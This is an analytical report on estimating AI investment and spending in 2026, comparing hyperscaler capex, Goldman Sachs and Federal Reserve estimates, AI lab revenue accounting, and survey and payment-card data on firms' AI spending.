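Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how leasing can keep construction spending out of a company's capex. In the March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh describes a project of about 2 gigawatts costing around $30 billion. Meta sold 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion to pay for construction. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 under successive four-year leases. Because the joint venture is building the campus, most of the $30 billion stays out of Meta's capex.

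However, $30 billion is only enough to pay for the buildings and power supply of a campus that size. Meta will presumably buy most of the chips itself and report them in its capex as usual. Leasing therefore keeps only the cheaper part of a data center out of capex.

The hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, according to a Moody's estimate that Van Nieuwerburgh cites, and $660 billion of that did not appear on their balance sheets. These payments are due over many years, so adding them to one year's capex would be a mistake.

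### How Goldman Sachs corrects the total

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) starts with stock analysts' average forecast for the US hyperscalers, $794 billion, and adjusts it as follows:

1. Subtract what the hyperscalers spent in 2022, because Goldman's analysts think nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI.
2. Add other American companies. For private AI companies, Goldman counts all the capex it can find in media reports. For listed companies with less exposure to AI, it counts only the excess over 2022.
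3. Add foreign companies involved in AI, again counting only the excess over 2022.
4. Remove finance leases where possible, since another company may have reported the same hardware as its own capex.
5. Divide the spending between countries, using the announced locations of projects.

The corrected total is $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. The uncorrected total of $794 billion is about $200 billion too low as a worldwide figure and about $200 billion too high as a US figure.

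| Year | US AI investment as a share of US GDP | World AI investment as a share of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 2027 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 2028 | 2.8% | 1.4% |

Goldman's weakest step is probably subtracting 2022 spending, which assumes that ordinary investment has not grown since. If ordinary investment would have grown by 10% a year without AI, Goldman wrongly counts $46 billion as AI spending for every $100 billion of capex in 2022. This is probably one reason its figure of 1.8% is higher than Furman's 1.3%, which counts only investment above a rising trend.

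Goldman checked its estimate in two ways. One compares the profits of companies that supply the buildout with what analysts had projected in 2022. The other combines official investment data with trade data. Both gave roughly $1 trillion for the world and just under $600 billion for the United States. That agreement makes a large arithmetic error unlikely, but both checks, like the estimate, measure growth since about 2022, so they have the same weakness.

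The figures for 2027 and 2028 are less certain because they extrapolate from capital spending forecasts that keep rising. Goldman's own strategists thought the 2027 consensus was too low. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom*, Goldman raised its forecast of total capital spending for 2025 through 2030 from $4.5 trillion to $5.3 trillion after one quarter's company results.

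The research firm TS Lombard expects the United States to spend about 2% of its GDP on AI and data centers in 2026, according to *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026). That share is close to Goldman's estimate, but the two firms divide world spending differently. TS Lombard puts more than 80% of a world total of $800 billion in the United States, or at least $640 billion. Goldman has a larger world total but puts only 58% of it in the United States.

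Roeloffs also reports estimates of $650 billion to $800 billion from several other firms and says they equal between 2% and 2.5% of the US economy. Those percentages are too high if the estimates include spending on data centers abroad, as hyperscaler capex does.

### The Federal Reserve's count of projects

Company filings show what companies have already spent, and construction plans help predict what they will spend next, because developers typically announce a data center about a year before they start building it.

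In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (2025), Brandsaas, Garcia and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board used such plans to forecast data center investment. Their records came from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks building projects. The Census Bureau draws the sample for its construction survey from the same source. Dodge's cost figure for a planned data center seems to include the servers as well as the building. The economists confirmed this for the largest recent projects by looking up their published costs.

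The calculation spreads each project's cost evenly over its construction period and adds up the projects:

investment in a month = sum of (project cost ÷ months of construction), over all projects under construction

A $1 billion data center typically takes 19 months to build, so it adds about $53 million a month. For projects still in planning, the economists also need to know whether and when construction will start. They estimated both from about 1,700 data center projects going back to 2003. Developers abandoned 33% of them and took an average of 11 months to break ground on the rest.

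The value of newly planned projects averaged about $7 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, then reached almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, assuming in each that a different random set of projects would be abandoned. On average across the simulations, investment rose from an annual rate of $180 billion at the end of 2025 to $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

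Nine in ten simulations gave between $240 billion and $450 billion for that quarter. The range is wide because a few projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate data center program, are enormous. The results fall into two clusters, depending on whether those projects are abandoned in the simulation.

The forecast seems to have been fairly accurate. Its central path implies roughly $415 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Furman's above-trend estimate for that quarter is about $430 billion, based on official data published a year after the Fed economists' last records. The two figures don't cover exactly the same equipment, so part of the match may be luck.

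Forecasts for 2027 depend on plans that developers had not yet made. If developers make new plans at a quarter of the 2024–25 pace, investment will be about $360 billion a year by the end of 2027. It will be about $610 billion if they match the 2024–25 pace, and about $930 billion if they double it.

If developers abandon 45% of projects, as they have in the worst years, rather than the historical 33%, average investment falls by 18%, because the share of projects that survives drops from 67% to 55%. The historical rate may be a poor guide to the current boom because it comes from much smaller projects. Only 169 projects in the sample cost more than $250 million, and those averaged $700 million. The average project planned in 2025 was expected to cost nearly $2 billion.

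### From one gigawatt to $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh covers a longer period and counts in gigawatts (GW), because developers describe data centers by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW). He prices a typical 200 MW AI campus, then scales up.

| Component | 200 MW campus | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Data center facility | $2.2 billion | $11 billion |
| Additional power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $2 billion |
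| Chips, servers and other IT equipment | $5.6 billion | $28 billion |
| Total | $8.2 billion | $41 billion |

The equipment cost comes from counting racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Cooling and other overheads take some of the 200 MW, which leaves about 167 MW for computing. That can run around 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At about $4 million each, the racks alone cost $4.7 billion.

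The next step is to decide how much capacity developers will build. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) gives the breakdown of 527 GW in the September version of the paper: 182.8 GW enters service from 2025 through 2032, another 117.2 GW follows later, and developers never complete 226.9 GW. In the model, developers therefore finish 35% of the total by 2032 and 57% eventually.

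At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW cost about $7.5 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's total for 2025–2032 is $10.3 trillion because it also includes what companies will spend before 2033 on data centers that open later. If the cost per gigawatt stays the same, this early spending accounts for the other $2.8 trillion, a bit under 60% of the later projects' total cost.

Spread over eight years, $10.3 trillion is almost $1.3 trillion a year. If that is 3.63% of GDP, then GDP would average about $35.5 trillion, which is consistent with growth of about 4% a year from 2025 in current dollars.

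Investment would have to rise steeply to reach that average. If US investment in 2025 and 2026 totals roughly $1 trillion, an estimate based on Goldman's figures and the company filings, the remaining $9.3 trillion would have to be invested over the following six years. That is about $1.55 trillion a year, or 4.2% of GDP, more than double the share Goldman and TS Lombard find for 2026.

### How many projects get built

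Each 10 GW that developers finish by 2032 adds $410 billion to the total, or about 0.14% of GDP a year. Equipment, including chips, is two-thirds of the cost, so a 10% rise in equipment prices would add about $700 billion. But people disagree much more about how many gigawatts will be built than about the cost of each one.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecasts 118 GW of installed US capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. That implies adding about 15 GW a year in the early 2030s, compared with an average of 23 GW a year from 2025 in Van Nieuwerburgh's scenario. At $41 billion per GW, adding 15 GW a year would cost about $620 billion annually, slightly more than Goldman's estimate of actual US spending in 2026. If BloombergNEF is right, AI investment may already be close to its long-run level in dollars and would shrink as a share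 of GDP.

S&P Global's (2026) forecast is much closer to Van Nieuwerburgh's. It estimates that the grid supplied 64 GW to US data centers in 2025 and will supply 183 GW in 2030, an average increase of about 24 GW a year. These figures include cryptocurrency mines, which most AI estimates leave out. Both forecasters have revised their numbers sharply upward. BloombergNEF raised its 2035 forecast by 83% in about seven months, so its lower figure may still rise.

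The United States has about 57 GW now, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Just How Big is the AI Buildout* (2026), so a buildout of 183 GW would add more than three times that amount. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200 MW campus uses as much electricity as 170,000 average households. At that rate, 183 GW would use as much as 155 million households, more than the United States has.

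Many of the plans are doubtful. Requests for grid connections in Texas exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026), and some applicants are considering several sites and may build on only one. State governments could stop other projects. In the summer of 2026, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centers, for up to a year, and Latitude Media reports that 15 state legislatures have considered temporary bans.

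About 35% of announced capacity may be built, according to the EconoTimes headline. That share of Van Nieuwerburgh's 527 GW is 184 GW, almost exactly the amount he expects by 2032. But if developers never build more than 35%, they will spend nothing on later projects, and total investment will drop to $7.5 trillion and the average to about 2.6% of GDP.

Van Nieuwerburgh's own drafts differ by about as much. In March he assumed 200 GW and got $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. By September he assumed fewer gigawatts but got a bigger total, apparently because he had added the early spending on data centers that open after 2032. Barber (2026), in *America’s Next Great Buildout*, mentions another version with a total nearer $9 trillion. The 3.63% figure is best read as the result of one plausible scenario, with very little precision in the second decimal place.

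### Railroads, electricity and fiber

Much of the attention to Van Nieuwerburgh's paper came from its comparison with earlier American investment booms. For example, Schneider (2026), in *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*, opens with the claim that AI is on track to take a larger share of US output than electricity, railroads, interstate highways or the internet did. The March draft gives these averages:

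| Boom | Years | Average share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6% |
| Telecoms and fiber | 1996–2003 | 0.8% |

By either Goldman's or TS Lombard's figures for 2026, AI investment is already above three of these averages but still below the one for railroads. The claim that AI will be the largest boom of all is therefore a forecast that depends on developers finishing the planned gigawatts of capacity.

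The historical figures are also rough. In the September version, railroads average 2.24% over 1870–1890. Telecoms average 1.10%, compared with 0.8% for the same years in the March version. According to EconoTimes, Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that he had assembled the historical numbers on different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

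That omission matters a lot because the AI figure includes chips. Chips in a data center, much like locomotives on a railroad, are expensive machines that wear out sooner than the structure they run on. Leaving out the IT equipment would reduce AI's 3.63% to about 1.2%, or roughly half the railroad figure. Adding locomotives to the railroad figure instead would also make the comparison fair, and would narrow AI's lead.

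The choice of years has a similar effect. Van Nieuwerburgh averages AI investment over eight years that might be its peak, and railroad investment over two decades or more that included some bad years. If AI investment averaged 3.63% of GDP for eight years and then 1% for the next twelve, its twenty-year average would be 2.05%, below the railroads' average. Goldman avoids this problem by comparing peaks. It finds that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at between 2% and 5% of GDP, a range that includes its own figure of 2.8% for AI in 2028.

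These shares don't account for how long the assets last. Railroad tracks and fiber-optic cables can stay in use for decades, even if the company that laid them goes bankrupt. AI chips have a much shorter economic life, and better chips can make them obsolete before they fail. Spending the same share of GDP on chips therefore leaves less lasting infrastructure.

Spending also has to continue after construction ends, because the IT equipment needs replacing. The 183 GW of capacity would contain about $5.1 trillion of it. If that equipment lasts five years and prices don't change, replacing it would cost about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 2.5% of GDP in 2032, without adding any capacity. Owners could spend less by running old chips for longer or by buying fewer, faster ones.

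## Sales reported by AI companies and totals from market researchers

Customers worldwide pay AI labs and application companies roughly $200 billion a year, based on the companies' own reports and on analysts' estimates for those that report nothing. Perhaps $120 billion of that comes from the United States, a little under 0.4% of US GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about three-quarters of the $200 billion. Market researchers publish much larger totals because they also count hardware, IT services and a far wider range of software.

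### Annualized and earned revenue

OpenAI is private and does not publish its accounts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected.

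Annualized revenue, or run rate, is an informal measure that scales a company's sales over a recent period up to a full year. The period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate, but it probably uses a month, because KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* reports that it gave investors an annualized figure for September alone.

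Anthropic reported annualized revenue of about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic also had to publish its earned revenue when it filed to sell shares to the public. The third-quarter figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and the rest come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*.

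| Period | Earned revenue | Scaled up to a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $19 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $46 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $68 billion |

Anthropic had more revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. When sales grow this fast, annualized revenue is far higher than revenue for the calendar year. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If sales continue at October's pace through December, its revenue for the year will be about $53 billion, a third less than its annualized revenue of $81 billion.

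Customers can also cut their spending whenever they like, so annualized revenue is not guaranteed. Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that 79% of the company's revenue in those nine months came from metered use and 21% from subscriptions. At the end of September, customers had signed contracts for just $13.8 billion of future revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Growth had already slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the filing with the $81 billion figure also includes a warning that it may slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*).

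### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

In September 2026, several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. A month later the reported figure was $50 billion, although the company had not lost any revenue. In *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills (2026) attributes the difference to sales made through cloud providers.

Many firms buy access to AI models through their cloud provider. Suppose a firm pays Amazon $100 to use Anthropic's model Claude, and Amazon keeps $16. Anthropic uses gross counting, so it reports $100 as revenue and $16 as an expense. Under net counting, it would report $84 of revenue and no expense, though it ends up with $84 either way.

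Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on the seller's role. Anthropic uses gross counting because it considers itself the principal in these sales, meaning the party that sets the price and is responsible for the service. OpenAI records only its share of certain partner sales. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

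Anthropic's revenue can be restated the other way. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of it in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). In 2025, Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar they sold for Anthropic, or $351 million in total, a Reuters calculation that 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, relays. If the partners still keep the same share, then

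net revenue = $81 billion × (1 − 0.48 × 0.16) ≈ $75 billion

| Annualized revenue | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (October) | $81 billion, as reported | about $75 billion |
| OpenAI (September) | about $70 billion | about $50 billion, as reported |
| Both | about $151 billion | about $125 billion |

Anthropic's sales are 16% larger than OpenAI's if both companies count gross sales, and 50% larger if both count net sales. Comparing the two figures as reported gives a difference of 62%.

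OpenAI has told investors and employees that gross counting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. The table supports this, showing a difference of about $6 billion, but that is only 8% of Anthropic's revenue. The choice of method matters much more for OpenAI.

This is probably because OpenAI's partners keep a far larger share. If all $70 billion had come through partners, they would have kept 29% of it. OpenAI sells many ChatGPT subscriptions directly, so the true share must be higher. If half of its sales went through partners, they kept 57% of that half. A partner that keeps that much is probably running the models on its own servers and paying for them, whereas Anthropic pays for much of its computing separately. If so, the two companies' net figures are still not quite comparable.

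Gross figures are the right measure of AI purchases because they include the partner's share, which customers also paid. Adding that share again as cloud revenue would count it twice.

### The other sellers

Cloud and software companies disclose much less about their AI sales. Alphabet, for example, does not report revenue from its Gemini models separately. *Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) fills such gaps with estimates from research firms and the press. Newton, an investor, added up what consumers and businesses paid for AI and got an annualized total of $116 billion to $140 billion.

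That total is already out of date. It appeared in July and uses a February figure of $25 billion for OpenAI and a May figure of $47 billion for Anthropic. Replacing those two with the latest gross figures, and keeping the rest, gives this:

| Seller | Annualized sales |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion |
| OpenAI | $70 billion |
| Google's Gemini | $15 billion |
| xAI and other labs | $4–8 billion |
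| Application companies | $50–70 billion |
| Less: fees that application companies pay to labs | −$25 billion |
| Total | $195–219 billion |

Newton subtracts the $25 billion because the labs' revenue already includes it.

Everything below the first two rows is uncertain. Application companies' sales have probably grown since July, which would raise the total, but so have the fees they pay to labs, which would lower it. Newton's list of application companies also includes Palantir and Databricks, which sold data software before the current boom. The total depends on how much of their revenue is counted as AI revenue, and a stricter definition would lower it.

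The sales of labs and application companies also leave out other purchases entirely, such as when a bank rents AI chips from a cloud provider to run its own model. These purchases could be large. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Hyperscalers use some of the rest for their own products, such as search and advertising, which brings in no AI revenue directly, but they do earn AI revenue from the part they rent to other firms.

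A bank like that would often run an open model, which anybody can download and use without paying the developer. These models still have a small share of users in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI used open models, and payment data that give a similar figure for businesses. It also reports that open models have recently gained a lot of ground on low-cost platforms popular with heavy users.

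### Money that goes around between labs and cloud providers

The estimate of $195–219 billion leaves out what labs pay for computing, which cloud providers report as revenue. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue. Newton assumes a similar share, 60%, for all the labs. On that assumption, adding cloud providers' AI revenue to the labs' revenue would count about 60 cents of every dollar of lab sales twice.

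Some of the money that labs pay cloud providers came from those providers as investment, an arrangement critics call circular funding. Suppose a provider invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on renting the provider's servers. The provider then reports $10 billion of revenue, even though no customer has bought any AI.

There are several real examples:

- Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by the end of June 2026, and Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud from May 2026 through April 2036, as EconoTimes reports.
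- Google owns part of Anthropic and resells its models. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.
- Microsoft paid for part of its stake in OpenAI with credits for its own cloud, which OpenAI then spent there.
- Nvidia invests in smaller cloud companies that use the money to buy Nvidia's chips.

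Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* reports that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in Anthropic's public offering. It lists all of them except Microsoft among Anthropic's computing suppliers.

According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $4.4 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025 and took in $2.5 billion from customers. Even if all of that customer money had gone to computing and infrastructure, investors would have had to cover the remaining $1.9 billion. In the same months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $33.2 billion from customers, which was enough to cover that spending.

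That could change if growth stalls. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 under its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of which are for computing. This is less than its annualized revenue of $81 billion but more than it is likely to earn in 2026.

Circular funding therefore inflates cloud providers' AI revenue more than the labs' revenue. An investment in a lab is not a sale, so it doesn't count as revenue for the lab. The table above mostly avoids this problem because it counts what customers pay labs and application companies.

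Two Stanford economists found that cloud providers' AI revenue has fallen nearly $1 trillion short of the hyperscalers' spending since 2024, according to Peck (2026) in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*. The economists count SpaceX, which owns xAI, as a hyperscaler.

### As a share of GDP

The sellers' customers are all over the world, and none of these companies' totals come with a full split by country. A rough substitute is the estimate by the forecasting firm Oxford Economics that the United States accounted for about 58% of the world's business spending on AI in 2025. Applying that to the whole range gives

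$195 billion × 0.58 = $113 billion, and $113 billion ÷ $32,475 billion = 0.35%

$219 billion × 0.58 = $127 billion, and $127 billion ÷ $32,475 billion = 0.39%

The 58% figure may be wrong for this purpose, because it includes hardware and IT services but not households. ChatGPT has a very large number of users outside the United States, although many pay nothing. Even if every customer were American, the total would be only 0.67% of US GDP.

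The worldwide total is about 0.2% of world GDP and about a fifth of the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in 2026. The total reflects the annual pace of purchases in late 2026, so purchases over the whole calendar year will be lower, by about $28 billion for Anthropic alone.

### AI labs within the software industry

GDP is a poor comparison for the labs' revenue, because that revenue includes money they pass on to suppliers. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, compare the sales of companies that produce AI models with the gross output of the software industry. Gross output is roughly an industry's total sales, before subtracting what it paid other industries for inputs, so the comparison is fair because both figures measure sales. The labs' foreign customers are also less of a problem, because US gross output includes what American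 companies produce for export.

They conclude that model producers, after extremely fast growth, now account for "a noticeable fraction" of the software industry's gross output. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Both can be true because a few customers spend so much. About 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September, and some 40 million smaller customers provided the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

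Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has risen by almost half since the second quarter, so the labs' share of the software industry is probably larger now.

### What is in Gartner's $2.59 trillion

Gartner (2026) forecasts that worldwide AI spending will reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, up 47% from 2025. That is about 13 times the estimate based on spending by the sellers' customers. The breakdown of Gartner's total explains most of the difference.

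| Category | 2026 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | $1,432 billion | 55% |
| AI services | $586 billion | 23% |
| AI software | $453 billion | 17% |
| AI cybersecurity | $51 billion | 2% |
| AI models | $33 billion | 1% |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | $30 billion | 1% |
| Application development platforms | $8 billion | 0.3% |
| AI data | $3 billion | 0.1% |

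More than half of Gartner's total is infrastructure, which includes AI chips, servers, networking equipment, devices and rented computing. Most of this is AI investment or sales within the AI industry. If Gartner records each sale at full price, it counts the same chip three times, first on its own, then as part of a server, and then in the rent that a lab pays.

Gartner's infrastructure category is over $400 billion larger than Goldman's $1 trillion estimate of AI investment, which suggests some double counting of this kind. The gap exists even though Goldman's figure includes buildings, which Gartner's category does not list. Gartner may be counting phones and laptops that can run AI, which could explain part of the gap, and rented computing could explain another part.

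Without infrastructure, the total is still $1.16 trillion, almost six times the sellers' estimate. Nearly all of that is services and software. The services are presumably mostly work by consultants and IT contractors who help firms install AI. If a firm spends $1 million on Claude and $5 million on consultants to connect it to its databases, it has in one sense spent $6 million on AI, but Anthropic receives only $1 million.

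Software spending is harder to judge because so much AI comes bundled with existing programs. If an office program goes from $30 to $35 a month when it gains an AI assistant, a researcher could count either $5 or the full $35 as AI spending. Across the software industry, that choice could easily change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

The models category looks much too small. Gartner forecast $32.6 billion of worldwide spending on AI models in 2026, but Anthropic's sales alone reached $33.2 billion by the end of September. Gartner may count subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools as software, but Anthropic's metered sales came to $26.3 billion in those nine months, about 80% of Gartner's full-year worldwide figure. The most likely explanation is that Gartner, which published the forecast in May, underestimated how fast the labs' sales would grow.

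Gartner's total therefore overstates AI purchases, and its category for AI models understates them. The total is more useful as a measure of how much business the AI boom brings to technology companies of every kind. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock says that technology companies and hyperscalers have driven most of the spending so far, and that other businesses have yet to spend heavily.

### Oxford Economics and IDC

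Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) puts global AI spending at $340 billion in 2025, compared with Gartner's $1,765 billion for the same year. Oxford Economics counts only what businesses spend from their technology budgets, mainly on IT services, software, cloud computing and hardware suited to AI.

Oxford Economics' total can't fully include the hyperscalers' data centers either, because the five largest hyperscalers had more than $400 billion of capex in 2025, which is more than its total for every industry in the world. Its figure is therefore much closer to a measure of AI purchases than Gartner's. But excluding infrastructure does not explain the whole gap, because Gartner's services and software categories alone came to $719 billion in 2025, more than twice Oxford Economics' total. The two firms must also differ greatly in which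 software and services they count as AI.

If American businesses accounted for 58% of the spending, they would have bought about $197 billion of AI in 2025, or 0.64% of US GDP. Oxford Economics expects growth of more than 30% a year through 2028. If the US share stays the same, that implies at least $256 billion in 2026, or about 0.8% of GDP. This is about twice the American share of sales by the labs and application companies, which is plausible because the larger figure includes consultants and hardware.

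*The $22.5 Trillion AI Opportunity* (2026), by the research firm IDC, gives the largest figure, but it is not comparable with the others. The $22.5 trillion is cumulative economic value from 2025 to 2031, and includes AI companies' revenue, their suppliers' activity, and the extra spending of workers and households who benefit from higher productivity. Most of it depends on gains that have not happened yet. IDC's other scenarios range from $18.1 trillion to $24.5 trillion.

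IDC expects this value to grow by 35.6% a year. If it grew at that rate every year, it would be about $1.1 trillion in 2025, $1.5 trillion in 2026 and $6.7 trillion in 2031, so close to a third of the total would come in the final year.

| Estimate | Amount | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by labs and application companies | $195–219 billion | Late 2026, annualized | Payments by households and businesses for AI models and applications |
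| Oxford Economics | $340 billion | 2025 | Businesses' spending on AI-related services, software, cloud computing and hardware |
| Gartner | $2.59 trillion | 2026 | AI services, software and models, plus chips, servers, networks, devices and rented computing |
| IDC | $22.5 trillion | 2025–2031, cumulative | AI revenue, suppliers' activity and spending that results from productivity gains |

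## What buyers spend, and how it compares with wages

Based on a survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta estimated that American firms expected to spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026, equal to 0.86% of US GDP or 1.7% of total worker pay. Spending varies widely among firms. More than half planned to spend $200 per employee or less, but a few hundred companies in payment records spend more than $10,000 per employee every month.

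### The Atlanta Fed survey

In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (2026), Barrero, Bloom and colleagues asked senior executives in March 2026 how much their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and would spend in 2026. They told the executives to include software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and support from IT staff.

Firms had spent $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, an increase of 52%. These averages give each firm a weight in proportion to its workforce, which allows the economists to multiply by the number of employees on private nonfarm payrolls:

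$2,068 × about 135 million employees ≈ $280 billion

The same calculation for 2025 gives about $184 billion, or 0.6% of that year's GDP.

Professional and business services firms expected to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026, up 74% from the year before. Manufacturers spent $672 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend nearly $900 in 2026. Larger firms planned to spend more per employee than smaller ones.

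The survey's definition of spending includes IT support and training, which are partly wages for a firm's own staff rather than purchases from other companies. Those wages are also in compensation of employees, so they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the 1.7%. Barrero and colleagues don't publish a breakdown, but if a quarter of the $280 billion were staff time, the amount paid to other companies would be $210 billion, or 0.65% of GDP.

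This probably explains some of the gap between the survey and the sellers' figures, which put American purchases from AI labs and application companies at $113–127 billion a year. Spending on hardware and consultants could explain much of the rest of the gap.

The 1.7% is too low for two other reasons. First, compensation of employees includes government workers' pay, while the survey covers only private firms, so AI spending is a somewhat larger share of private payrolls. Second, the 2026 figure is what firms planned in March. Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, and its customers probably hadn't budgeted for all of that increase.

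### How a few answers move the total

Barrero and colleagues replaced every answer above the 99th percentile with the value at that percentile. Without this cap, average spending in 2026 would be $3,108 per employee.

| Spending per employee in 2026 | Implied total | Share of GDP | Share of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200, the most that over half of firms expected to spend | $27 billion | 0.08% | 0.2% |
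| $2,068, the capped average | $280 billion | 0.86% | 1.7% |
| $3,108, the uncapped average | $420 billion | 1.3% | 2.6% |

About 1% of the answers therefore decide whether the total is $280 billion or $420 billion.

The cap limits how much one mistaken answer can change the results. Suppose a firm with 1% of the sample's workers plans to spend $2,000 per employee and its executive types an extra zero. Without the cap, that mistake would raise the average by $180 and the national total by $24 billion. But if the highest answers are correct, the cap removes real spending. Some of those answers might also come from companies that build data centers or sell AI. Part of their spending would then be AI investment, which doesn't belong in a total of purchases.

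The top 10% of firms planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, 14 times the $200 figure. Even that understates how uneven the spending is. If all firms were the same size, with half spending $200 per employee and the next 40% spending $1,000, the top 10% would have to spend nearly $15,700 per employee for the average to reach $2,068. They would then account for three-quarters of all spending.

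### Stanford's $285 billion

Barrero and colleagues call their total "eerily close" to an estimate of $285 billion from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). The agreement is a coincidence, because the HAI figure measures private investment, meaning money from venture capital funds and other private financing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts this investment at $285.9 billion for American AI companies in 2025. OpenAI raised $40 billion this way in March 2025. Companies in California received over 75% of the national total, because the labs are based there.

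A bank's spending on coding tools counts toward the Atlanta Fed's total but not Stanford's. The two totals also cover different years. The survey's total for 2025 is about $100 billion below Stanford's.

Oxford Economics' forecast of business spending is a fairer check. It implies at least $256 billion for the United States in 2026, which is reasonably close to $280 billion, although the two definitions don't match exactly.

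### What payment records add

Executives may not know what their firms spend on AI, especially if each department buys its own tools. Payment records avoid that problem. The best-known set belongs to Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 American businesses.

Ramp's customers upload a receipt or invoice for each payment. Ramp's software reads each line and identifies AI products by seller and description, which helps when one bill covers several products. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to chatbots and coding agents, tokens, and rented AI chips as AI spending. It then divides each firm's monthly total by its number of employees.

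The first column below comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). The September figures come from Ramp's index, and the October figures come from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) by Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist.

| AI spending per employee per month | Published in June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $11.38 | $15.70 | $16.32 |
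| Top 10% of firms | $611 | $813 | $801 |
| Top 1% of firms | $7,449 | $9,568 | about $10,200 |

The table includes only firms that pay for AI, and the figures for the top groups are medians within each group. In October, the median firm in the top 1% spent $10,200 per employee, about 625 times as much as the median firm in the table. The top 1% is fewer than 500 companies, since about 57% of Ramp's customers paid for AI that month.

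Over a year, the median firm's spending comes to $196 per employee, almost the same as the survey's $200. The match is partly luck, because the survey includes firms that spend nothing on AI and also counts spending on training, hardware and staff. In both sources, though, the typical firm spends very little.

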